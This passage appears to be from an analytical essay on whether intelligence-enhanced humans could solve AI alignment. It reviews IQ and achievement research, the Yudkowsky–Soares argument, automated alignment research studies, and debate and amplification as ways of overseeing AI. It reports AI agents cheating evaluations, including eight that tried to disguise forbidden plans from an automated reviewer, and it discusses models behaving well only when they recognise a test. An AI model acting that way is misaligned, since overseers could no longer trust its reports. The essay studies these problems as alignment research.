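*Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*, a page from RIOT IQ, which sells IQ tests, gives odds ratios of about 3.6 for doctorates and 4.5 to 5 for publications. Odds ratios overstate how much more likely a common outcome is, so the top quarter was less than 3.6 times as likely to earn a doctorate.

*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) compared people whose highest degree was at the same level, in a sample of 1,586 from the top 1%. The share with a patent or scientific publication rose with their score at 13, so better qualifications don't seem to be the only reason higher scorers achieved more. Lubinski and Benbow report similar results after allowing for the quality of people's universities.

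Most people in the top 1% never become researchers. By middle age, the about 1,650 people in two SMPY cohorts had together published 7,572 refereed articles and secured 681 patents, but only 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, according to Lubinski, Benbow and Kell's *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2014).

### One in 10,000

SMPY also followed a much higher-scoring group. Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006), in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, compared 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% before the age of 13 with 586 graduate students from the best American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. Both groups were in their mid-30s by then.

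| | Top 0.01% at age 13 | Elite graduate students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earned a doctorate | 52% | 78% |
| Held a patent | 14.5% | 26.6% |
| Had a medical degree, a top-50 university post or an income of $100,000 | 43.2% | 29.6% |

People identified by a single test in childhood did about as well overall as students whom top departments had chosen as adults. They also earned doctorates at about twice the rate of SMPY's ordinary top-1% cohorts. But the graduate students were clearly ahead on patents, even when the researchers counted only the people who had qualified through mathematics, 19.0% of whom held a patent.

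Lubinski and Benbow report a similar gap at age 50. By then, 12% of one group of 677 precocious children had become eminent, compared with 20% of 605 elite graduate students. The graduate students were also very able, but they had chosen a field and worked in it about 50 hours a week. Those who became leaders in science were more interested in their subject than the rest and spent more time on it. If enhancement raised intelligence without affecting interest or stamina, it would probably add most to research when given to people who already had both.

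*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) uses a more specialised test, the International Mathematical Olympiad, and traces the careers of teenagers who took part between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations. Compounded over 21 points, that comes to 1.7 times as many publications and 2.5 times as many citations. Olympiad scores also reflect years of training and a love of mathematics, so these differences can't be attributed to general intelligence alone.

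### Opportunity

Agarwal and Gaule also found that participants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications and receive 56% fewer citations than equally talented participants from rich countries. By the figures above, this gap in later output is about as large as the one associated with scoring 16 to 19 points lower.

The psychologist Lewis Terman's study, which began in the early 1920s, shows the effect of opportunity even more clearly. He followed 1,528 children from roughly the top 1%, and 27% of the men but only 4% of the women earned doctorates. Among the top-1% children whom SMPY found in the 1970s, 28% of the men and 24% of the women did. Talented girls had presumably not become more intelligent in fifty years, but many more of them could now have a career.

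Enhanced children would need the same educational opportunities as other talented children. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviews evidence that talented students who had more science and mathematics education before university later earned more patents and published more. This held even after researchers partly accounted for mathematical ability. Students can get this extra schooling now, without waiting for gene editing.

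### Thresholds and weak effects

Nobel Prizes are so rare that the absence of a winner among the 1,528 children in Terman's study proves very little, though critics of intelligence testing often cite it. Roughly one in a million Americans of that generation won one in science. Even if every winner had come from the top 1% in intelligence, a child in that group would have had a one in 10,000 chance of winning, and there would have been only about a 14% chance that 1,528 such children included a winner. Critics also point out that Terman tested and rejected two boys who later won, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez. Those rejections do show how easily one childhood test can miss somebody exceptional.

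Some psychologists believe that extra intelligence stops helping creativity above a threshold, often placed at an IQ of about 120. Wai and Brown find little consistent support for this. Several of the studies in favour were small, their estimates of the threshold differ, and larger studies have not found one. Emanuel Jauk and colleagues, who tested 297 adults in 2013, found thresholds for how many original ideas people produced on a test, but none for their creative achievements in life.

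A weak effect of cognitive ability on achievement is harder to dismiss than a threshold. Wai and Brown cite a meta-analysis in which the correlation between cognitive ability and creative achievement was only 0.16. For achievement in science it was 0.19, which means that ability accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Much of this research relied on a questionnaire in which people report their own achievements. The meta-analysis also left out studies of gifted people, so it provides little evidence about people at the top of the ability range.

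Studies of the top of the range have a different problem, called range restriction. When everyone in a group has similar ability, ability can't explain much of the difference between them, however much it matters in general. If the correlation in the whole population is *r*, and the group's spread of ability is a fraction *u* of the population's, the correlation inside the group falls to:

*r′* = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

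In the top 1%, *u* is about 0.31, because most people there are only just above the cutoff. A correlation of 0.5 in the population would shrink to 0.18 within this group.

Selection further hides the effect of intelligence. Universities and laboratories choose people for persistence as well as intelligence, so the less intelligent people they accept are likely to be unusually persistent. Comparing them with their colleagues makes intelligence look less important than it was for being accepted. Studies that start with famous scientists instead overstate its importance, because they leave out equally intelligent people who never became famous.

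Ability is also hard to separate from the choices that able people make. García, Garriga and Zimmermann (2025), economists writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describe research performance as a result of ability, choices and luck. More able researchers may choose better fields and co-authors, so part of the apparent effect of ability may come from those choices. This matters less for enhancement, because an enhanced researcher could presumably make better choices too. The advantages of a wealthy family are a more serious problem, because enhancement would not provide them.

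### Whether returns increase

Benson-Tilsen thinks the returns to intelligence increase, so that going from an IQ of 130 to 160 adds much more to what someone can do for the world than going from 100 to 130, though he marks this "citation needed". The claim is central to his case for strong enhancement, because if each extra point were worth the same, a method that gave many people a few points could do as much good as one that gave a few people many points.

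The patent figures allow a rough test. The table estimates each group's average IQ from the normal curve:

| Group | Average IQ | Share holding a patent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American adults | 100 | about 1% |
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% | 136 | 4.8% |
| Top quarter of the top 1% | 147 | 13.2% |
| Top 0.01% | 159 | 14.5% |

Between IQs of 100 and 136, each additional point is associated with an increase of about 0.1 percentage points in the share of people who hold patents. Between 136 and 147, the increase is nearly 0.8 percentage points per IQ point, as Benson-Tilsen would expect. But from 147 to 159 it falls back to about 0.1, or to 0.5 if the top group includes only people selected for mathematics.

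That doesn't show that returns diminish above 147. People in the top 0.01% group were only about 34 when researchers surveyed them, so they had had less time to obtain patents. They had also qualified with one very high score, which some of them probably reached partly by luck. SMPY's top quarter may have included more people from far up the scale than the normal curve implies, which would make the rise between 136 and 147 look too steep. The data fit increasing returns up to about 3 standard deviations (SD) above the mean, but don't settle what happens beyond that.

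In 1957 the physicist William Shockley suggested why returns to ability might increase. He noticed that a few scientists in each laboratory published far more than the rest, and proposed that publishing a paper depends on about eight abilities whose effects multiply, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop. Someone 50% better at all eight would be about 26 times (1.5⁸) as productive.

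Enhancement would add less if it improved only some of the eight factors in Shockley's model. Improving three of them by 50% would multiply output by about 3.4. A person who is hopeless at one will publish little, however good she is at the others. Shockley counted papers, but their number is a poor guide to their value. According to *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), economists have struggled even to estimate how productivity varies among researchers.

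### The tail calculation

Even without increasing returns for each person, enhancement could greatly increase the number of exceptional people. Benson-Tilsen works through an example in which 10% of the population, chosen at random, gains 0.5 SD. About one person in 31,600 is above +4 SD (an IQ of 160), and one in 4,300 is above +3.5 SD. Everyone in the second group who used the method would move above +4, so such people would become about seven times as common among users. In the whole population, their number would be multiplied by:

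0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6

In his second example, a tenth as many people use the method, but each gains 3 SD. Everyone who started above +1 SD, about one person in six, would pass +4 SD. That would make people above +4 SD 5,000 times as common among users as they were before, and about 50 times as common in the whole population. Among 8 billion people, the weaker method would raise their number from about 250,000 to 400,000, and the stronger one would raise it to nearly 13 million.

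The difference is even greater at +7 SD, the level he wants researchers to reach. On the same assumptions, the stronger method would produce about 2,500 people above +7 SD. The weaker one would most likely produce none, despite having ten times as many users.

These calculations assume that the method works equally well for everyone, including people who are already exceptional, and that the normal curve holds at its far end. They also count people rather than discoveries. Research would not go 50 times faster if 13 million people with IQs above 160 competed for the same laboratories, journals and problems as 250,000 do now.

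### Harder problems and repeated discoveries

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found diminishing returns to research across the American economy, as well as in computer chips. They estimated that the country must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. If all its researchers became ten times as productive, that would make up for about 43 years of increasing difficulty:

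13 × log₂(10) ≈ 43 years

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, dispute part of this explanation. They infer from how many people work in research and what they earn, not from tests, that the average ability of researchers fell substantially as the field expanded and drew in people less suited to it. If they are right, research has become less productive partly because of who does it, which makes enhancement more promising. But problems may still be getting harder, and *Scientific stagnation*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, notes that this could also hold back a technological singularity driven by faster computers.

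Another reason for doubt is that several people often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). If a discovery is likely once the necessary ideas and instruments exist, an exceptional person may bring it forward by only a few years.

This argument is weaker for the problems enhancement is supposed to solve. A list of repeated discoveries includes only problems that at least two people of their time could solve, so it provides no evidence about problems that no one could solve. Making a discovery a few years earlier could also be very valuable if it was needed before superhuman AI arrived.

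### Thinking and measuring

How much intelligence can add also depends on the field. In mathematics, one person can make a lot of progress just by thinking. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, before he announced a proof in 1993. A reviewer's questions exposed a serious gap, which Wiles repaired the following year with Richard Taylor's help. He needed other people to check the argument, but he didn't need any new measurements.

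Einstein needed some measurements to develop general relativity, though not many. He knew that objects of different weights fall at the same rate. Astronomers had also established in 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, so he could check his equations against the orbit in 1915. Wai and Brown point out that his theory counts as a scientific advance only because experiments later supported it.

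In other parts of physics, people have had the right idea and then waited decades for confirmation. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012, after building a collider 27 kilometres around. String theory has occupied many brilliant physicists since the 1970s, but no experiment has yet confirmed a prediction that sets it apart from its rivals. Greater intelligence might have produced a cleverer test in either case, but it would not have been enough to build the collider.

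Medical research depends even more on waiting, because nobody can deduce from first principles whether a drug is safe over ten years. Amdahl's law would therefore especially limit how much enhanced researchers could speed it up.

People who disagree about enhancement tend to disagree about which of these fields alignment research resembles. Yudkowsky and Soares, who use Einstein as their example, think it resembles general relativity because researchers must get the theory right before a superhuman system exists to test it on. Benson-Tilsen expects philosophical problems. Very intelligent people have worked on some philosophical questions for over two thousand years without agreeing on the answers, which is a discouraging precedent, though he could reply that this is why more intelligence is needed.

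Anthropic took the opposite view in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), arguing that safety problems are hard to foresee, so researchers have to develop their methods through repeated experiments on the most capable models available. On this view, alignment is closer to engineering or medicine, and an enhanced researcher without access to such models would have little to work with.

Both views could be right about different parts of the work. Researchers can measure whether a training method makes today's models more honest, and extra intelligence would mainly help them choose what to measure. Experiments on weaker systems can't fully show whether the result will still hold for a system much more intelligent than its makers. Enhancement would probably help more with that question, provided it can be answered by thinking at all.

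### Nobody at +7 SD

All of this evidence comes from people no more than about 4 or 5 SD above the mean, so extending it to +7 SD requires an assumption about the shape of the relationship. The two patent figures from within the top 1% are for people averaging about +2.4 and +3.1 SD. A straight line through them predicts that 58% of people at +7 SD would hold a patent. A logistic curve, which assumes that the odds rise by the same factor with each SD, predicts 98%.

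The two methods can also be checked against real people at +4 SD. The straight line gives 23% and the logistic curve 36%, but the actual figure was 14.5%, or 19.0% among those selected for mathematics. Even allowing for that group's younger age, neither method did well less than 1 SD beyond the data it used, and +7 SD is nearly 4 SD beyond those data.

A better curve would still predict only how many people at +7 would hold a patent. Benson-Tilsen wants them to solve problems that no one else has been able to solve, and no study of existing people can measure how often they would succeed.

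## Whether enhanced researchers could solve alignment in time

The problem that advocates of strong enhancement most want enhanced researchers to solve is alignment. The bridge argument, that they would need to solve it only once, has five premises, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in several places:

1. Alignment is solvable. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "likely solvable in principle" on If Anyone Builds It.
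2. Today's researchers cannot tell a sound solution from an attractive wrong one. Yudkowsky and Soares think that when researchers believe they have solved alignment, their belief is poor evidence that they have.
3. Somewhat more intelligent people could tell the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares put the level "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann.
4. Those people would keep human motives, because they would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else.
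5. They would have enough time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades.

MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, which Carlsmith quotes, reports that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They would first enhance humans, for example through whole brain emulation, and then leave alignment to those smarter people.

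### What solving alignment once requires

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish building an AI system from growing one. Companies now grow their systems by training them on huge amounts of data, and find out afterwards how they behave. Enhanced researchers would have to work out how to build a superintelligence that was aligned and stable. A single, limited gain in intelligence might be enough for this, because the researchers would not have to become superintelligent themselves.

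The design would have to be stable because an aligned system would probably go on to improve itself or design its successors. Before long, no human could check the results, enhanced or not, so each version would have to pass its alignment on to the next. If each step has a chance *p* of losing it, the chance that alignment survives *n* steps is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 1% risk of failure per step, alignment would survive 100 steps only 37% of the time. For a 95% chance of surviving all 100, the risk per step could be no more than about one in 2,000. This assumes the risk is the same at every step. The odds would be better if a system noticed and repaired small faults in its successors, and worse if its faults made later faults more likely. In either case, solving alignment once would take a design that keeps its goals as its abilities change, not just one model that behaves well.

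Enhanced researchers might be able to aim for something less than an aligned superintelligence. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* discusses an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Creating one can't be harder than creating an aligned superintelligence, which would itself count as an alignment MVP. If enhanced people built one, they could leave much of the remaining work to it. But the plan would then depend on AI doing alignment research, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to avoid.

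A solution would also have to be adopted by everyone capable of building a superintelligence. If the safe design were slower or more expensive, some developers would be tempted to use another, so somebody would still have to stop them.

### Whether a solution exists

Nobody has proved that alignment is solvable. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that complete containment is impossible, because no procedure can decide for every possible program whether running it would cause harm. But engineers can choose a design they are able to analyse, just as programmers can prove that a particular program will finish even though no method can settle this for all programs.

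Alignment is therefore probably solvable in principle, but the bridge argument also requires that people at an attainable level of intelligence be able to solve it within a few decades, which solvability in principle doesn't guarantee.

Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers must succeed on the "first critical try", because a misaligned superintelligence would not give them another. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, similarly argues that such problems, where nobody can learn by failing, require unusually good theory and foresight. Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over if it had a real chance, but he replies that evidence can still support predictions about untried situations. For example, someone who knows Bob well can be confident, before handing him a knife, that he won't stab anyone with it.

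This works for Bob because he probably hasn't spent years pretending to be harmless. An AI system might behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests, and Carlsmith considers this a crucial problem. He thinks experiments could help researchers detect such behaviour, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect today's researchers to solve the problem.

### Telling sound solutions from wrong ones

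Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano about alignment. Yudkowsky thought he and Christiano were both honest, yet people still couldn't work out who was right. In a post that a commenter quotes under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky says he no longer expects present civilisation to solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because it can't distinguish real progress from bogus progress.

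The long disagreement supports his premise about today's researchers, but it is also a problem for his plan, because enhanced researchers would have to convince governments and companies, whose leaders would mostly be unenhanced. If those leaders can't tell which of two present-day experts is right, they may not recognise a correct solution from someone much more intelligent either. In his post, Yudkowsky also blames "academic bureaucracy", which more intelligent researchers would not necessarily fix.

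A rough calculation shows how much better researchers might have to become at rejecting wrong ideas. Suppose that one in 100 proposed solutions is sound, and that experts accept 90% of the sound ones:

| Share of wrong proposals that experts accept | Chance that an accepted proposal is sound |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 4% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

The rate of accepting wrong proposals is 200 times lower in the bottom row than in the top row. Better ideas would also help, because a larger share of the proposals would be sound. But if enhancement only made people better at arguing persuasively, it could lead to more wrong proposals that seem right.

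On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect enhanced people to get better at rejecting mistakes. They suggest that such people might notice when they were rationalising, and might reach the point where they succeed whenever they expect to. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who repeatedly believed they were close to making gold.

The comparison is awkward for their argument because one of those alchemists was Isaac Newton, who wrote about a million words on alchemy. Einstein and von Neumann, their two benchmarks, also made serious mistakes. In 1936 Einstein submitted a paper concluding that gravitational waves do not exist, and angrily withdrew it after the journal sent him a referee's criticisms. He later corrected the conclusion. In 1932 von Neumann published an argument that no deeper theory with hidden variables could underlie quantum mechanics.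 The mathematician and philosopher Grete Hermann criticised one of its central assumptions in 1935, but few physicists noticed until John Bell made a similar criticism in the 1960s.

Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this is why they want people more intelligent than Einstein or von Neumann. But these examples suggest that someone's ability to make discoveries can improve much faster than her ability to find her own mistakes. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed studies of ordinary people and found that the tendency to favour one's own side had little relation to intelligence. Those studies can't show what happens far above the human range, but they give no reason to assume the bias would disappear there. An enhanced researcher would probably still need critics about as able as she was, which is a reason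 to enhance many people rather than one.

### Carlsmith's challenge

Carlsmith treats enhanced human labour as an option if neither today's researchers nor AI researchers can solve alignment. But he says in a note that anyone who expects failure even from safe AI researchers who are at least as good as the best experts "need[s] some story about why" enhanced humans would do better. The AI researchers would be faster and easier to copy than enhanced people.

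Some problems may require an insight that no amount of expert-level work can replace. Ten thousand competent physicists might not have produced general relativity as early as Einstein did. However, developers could presumably make AI systems more capable too, so the need for greater insight doesn't by itself favour enhanced humans over AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a better answer to Carlsmith's challenge, that nobody knows how to build safe AI researchers. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment would be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that people could not check whether its proposal was safe. The challenge is therefore much stronger against someone who thinks trustworthy AI would fail to solve alignment than against someone who doubts that anyone can build trustworthy AI. It also shows that the case for enhanced people depends at least as much on their motives as on their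 ability.

### Whether their motives would be safe

Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of its authors' reputation and the peer review behind it. People often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system. This is an advantage for enhanced researchers, because most people would have to accept their solution without understanding it.

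As Carlsmith warned, though, human motives have been safe partly because society constrains individuals. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, and he points out that this applies to human goals too. Humans are also not especially "corrigible", meaning willing to let others correct them or shut them down. If an enhancement method changed people's values too much, it would lose most of its advantage over AI.

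Alignment work could remove the constraints that normally keep people safe, because whoever designs a superintelligence may be able to decide whose goals it pursues. Hardly anyone has had the opportunity to take power that an enhanced researcher would have. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could reasonably worry about this. They want a well-designed institution, visibly altruistic people, and slow enhancement, and they think others have some chance of telling who is actually kind.

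These safeguards favour enhancing adults, who can be interviewed and have a record of how they treat others, unlike embryos. The institution would still have to constrain people more intelligent than those running it, which is a version of the oversight problem. But this version would be easier because the difference in intelligence would be smaller, the researchers would work at human speed, and several of them could check one another. Beren Millidge objects that enhanced people would themselves need aligning, which is therefore a serious risk for this plan but probably not a decisive one.

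### Whether there would be time

Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement could not save anyone from a superintelligence built in 2028 or 2032. They also say the plan can't run alongside AI development, because even if AI helped to enhance people soon, those people probably couldn't solve alignment under the pressure of an arms race. Enhanced researchers would therefore have enough time only if governments halted the race towards superintelligence.

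Even if enhanced people needed only ten years to solve alignment, the halt would have to last about 30 years from the birth of the first enhanced children, plus the time needed to develop the technology. Yudkowsky himself has doubted that genetically engineered people would arrive in time, and would exempt AI trained only on biology from a halt so that it could speed up enhancement.

A 30-year halt would also give ordinary researchers 30 years to work on alignment. If they could solve it in that time, enhanced researchers would not be needed. The bridge argument therefore works only if alignment is too hard for ordinary researchers with decades to spare but not too hard for enhanced ones. Yudkowsky's estimate that 30 to 50 years would not be enough supports only the first condition. It gives no reason to think that people one or two steps beyond Einstein could solve the problem, which might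 require people five steps beyond him.

Carlsmith thinks that if the world could restrain AI development for long enough, it would make sense to get as far as possible using the labour people trust most, possibly including enhanced humans. He considers it unwise to count on that much restraint, and would rather try to automate alignment research.

### Having AI do the research instead

AI researchers could work at the same speed as the systems that advance AI's capabilities, so the plan would need less of a slowdown. Whether it would be safe depends on how well people could evaluate the work. Carlsmith describes three kinds of research:

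- In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a score has improved, such as how often a model lies in a test.
- In normal science, they judge experiments, predictions and mathematical arguments. This is less precise, but scientists have a good record of doing it.
- In conceptual research, they have little to rely on except thinking about it. Philosophy is his main example, and people's record of reaching agreement there is much weaker.

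Carlsmith doesn't count general relativity as conceptual research in his sense, because its predictions could be tested. Einstein is therefore a weaker precedent for alignment, where nobody can safely test the most important prediction. Carlsmith expects AI to first automate the work that is easier to check, and hopes it can then help people evaluate the rest.

#### Ten failures with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI researchers on problems with a numerical score. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried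 again, using what the others had found. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every test to score above zero. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

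The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

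The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But at about $4 an hour each, five agents running for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips on which they trained the models, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction, a more discouraging result for enhancement. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reports that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. People's ideas already seem to add little on problems where agents can score the solutions, so more intelligent people might mainly help by designing better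 tests.

In an early experiment, a weaker AI system also helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on the alignment tests, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is a small step towards AI systems aligning their successors, although the tests covered only the same ten failures.

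The study provides little direct evidence about alignment problems that nobody can score. When the agents had only one test to improve against, their methods did not generalise, so even on problems that can be scored, success depended on having several good measures of the same failure. Chen and colleagues warn that there are no tests for unknown failures, and that some failures might appear only over days of work. They cite Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated research is dangerous where flawed human judgement would miss errors.

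The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. Monitors could look for such cheating because the researchers had written down the rules and kept some test data secret. Cheating would be much harder to define in conceptual research.

#### Two questions without a score

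Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents less clearly defined work. They took the central questions from two unpublished AI papers, one on how language models adopt personas and the other on detecting changes in tabular data that could mislead a model. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper on each question. People who had worked on the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

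They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their initial ideas resembled the human researchers' own. But they gave up good ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several ways of detecting changed data, none of which worked, and wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals offered no advantage. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap".

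Such a mistake could be disastrous in alignment research, where failing to find signs of deception does not show that a model is honest. The agents also handled criticism badly. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

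Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. The result therefore doesn't show that AI can already judge research better than it can do it. To be useful for alignment, an AI reviewer would also have to accept the rare sound proposal.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches, and some of the study's leaders were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when given one of the same tasks, so the results did not depend on one model. But companies have since released stronger models, and the study can't show how long the weakness will last.

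The human experts could recognise the failures because they had spent months on the same questions and the agents' work was clearly below their standard. But nobody has a solution to the alignment problem to compare with an AI system's proposal, and as AI agents get better at research, their remaining mistakes may become harder to see. Enhanced humans might help with the weakness Kirgis and colleagues found, but ordinary experts could still detect it in their study.

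### What the bridge argument needs

Enhanced humans would contribute most if AI stayed weak at research judgement. Unless AI development were halted, companies would probably improve AI's judgement long before enhanced children grew up. A halt could keep that judgement weak, and ordinary researchers could still use existing AI on problems whose solutions they can score. Waiting for enhanced people would be justified only if the remaining problems were too hard for ordinary researchers using AI, but solvable by enhanced ones.

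The argument holds only if all five of its premises are true. If, for illustration, each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. A plan with those odds could still be worth pursuing if the other options were worse. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that success would be easy or guaranteed, and they recommend working on several alternatives to AI development.

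The premise about ability would be the easiest to test before anyone relied on it. Enhanced researchers could state how confident they were that new proofs, experiments and engineering designs would hold up, and others could compare that confidence with the results. If they were still badly overconfident, there would be little reason to trust them with a problem that allowed only one attempt. Good results would be encouraging but not conclusive, because every test would come from a field where someone could eventually check the answer.

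## How much a smarter overseer helps in theory

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 and 97 do. If all of an AI system's work were this easy to check, people could oversee it without becoming more intelligent, but much of it isn't. No short calculation shows that a business plan will succeed or that a design for a superintelligence is safe. Debate and amplification, two of the main proposals for scalable oversight, are meant to turn such questions into ones a person can check.

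### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) begins with tasks that people can do themselves, which an AI system can learn by copying people. Some tasks are too hard for a person to do, but she can still recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip. In harder cases, the work may contain a flaw too subtle for her to notice, so she needs another AI system to point it out. But that system may be wrong about the flaw, so she needs to hear a reply to the criticism, and then a reply to the reply.

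Debate gives her all of these. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

"AI Safety via Debate" compares debate to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a champion program has made a good move, but she can watch two copies of the program play on from there and count the score at the end. The best move depends on an enormous number of possible games, but a single game between strong players is good evidence about it.

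Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they take to solve, makes the idea more precise. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class NP contains the problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a "yes" answer, given suitable evidence. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. Nearly all computer scientists believe PSPACE is larger than NP.

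Suppose the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm *H*, and two debaters, Alice and Bob, make statements *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on about a question *q*. Alice wants the judge to answer yes. She can be sure of winning if:

there is an *x*₁ such that, for every *x*₂, there is an *x*₃ such that … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = yes

With a single statement from Alice, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in NP. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, assuming optimal play.

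One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her count, so she says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The first figure is correct, so Bob challenges the second, and Alice has to split that range too. After six or seven rounds she is claiming that 57 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 19. A range of a trillion numbers would take about 40 rounds. The judge only has to add and to check whether one number is prime, but the debaters have to know how many primes are in each range.

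The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and leave it to experiments to test whether real people can judge well enough. In their first test, a simple image classifier saw only six pixels of each image, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% without changing the classifier.

### Amplification

Amplification answers a hard question by splitting it into parts that a human with AI helpers can handle. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed the following procedure in 2018:

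1. A person receives a question that she can't answer, and splits it into smaller ones.
2. AI helpers answer the smaller questions, splitting them further if necessary.
3. She combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the AI system to give that answer directly, so that it can help with harder questions next time.

Splitting questions multiplies the work quickly. If each question has five parts, ten levels of splitting produce nearly ten million small questions. The training in the fourth step is meant to spare people from going through them all.

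In complexity theory, amplification can also reach PSPACE, but it is harder for people than debate because they have to think of the right smaller questions. If someone checking a drug trial never asks how many patients dropped out, she may reach the wrong conclusion even if all her other questions are answered correctly. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to bring up the dropouts.

Irving and colleagues illustrate another difference between debate and amplification with the choice of a holiday destination. If a judge can compare any two places, a debate needs only two statements. Alice names a place, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Amplification by comparing pairs would need about ten levels of comparisons to choose among 1,000 places.

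Enhancement has a clear use in basic amplification, because a smarter person might find better ways to split a question. But developers could also train an AI to find the questions most likely to expose a wrong answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relates both methods to "factored cognition", in which a person divides a difficult task into pieces that each take a manageable amount of time.

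### How good the judge has to be

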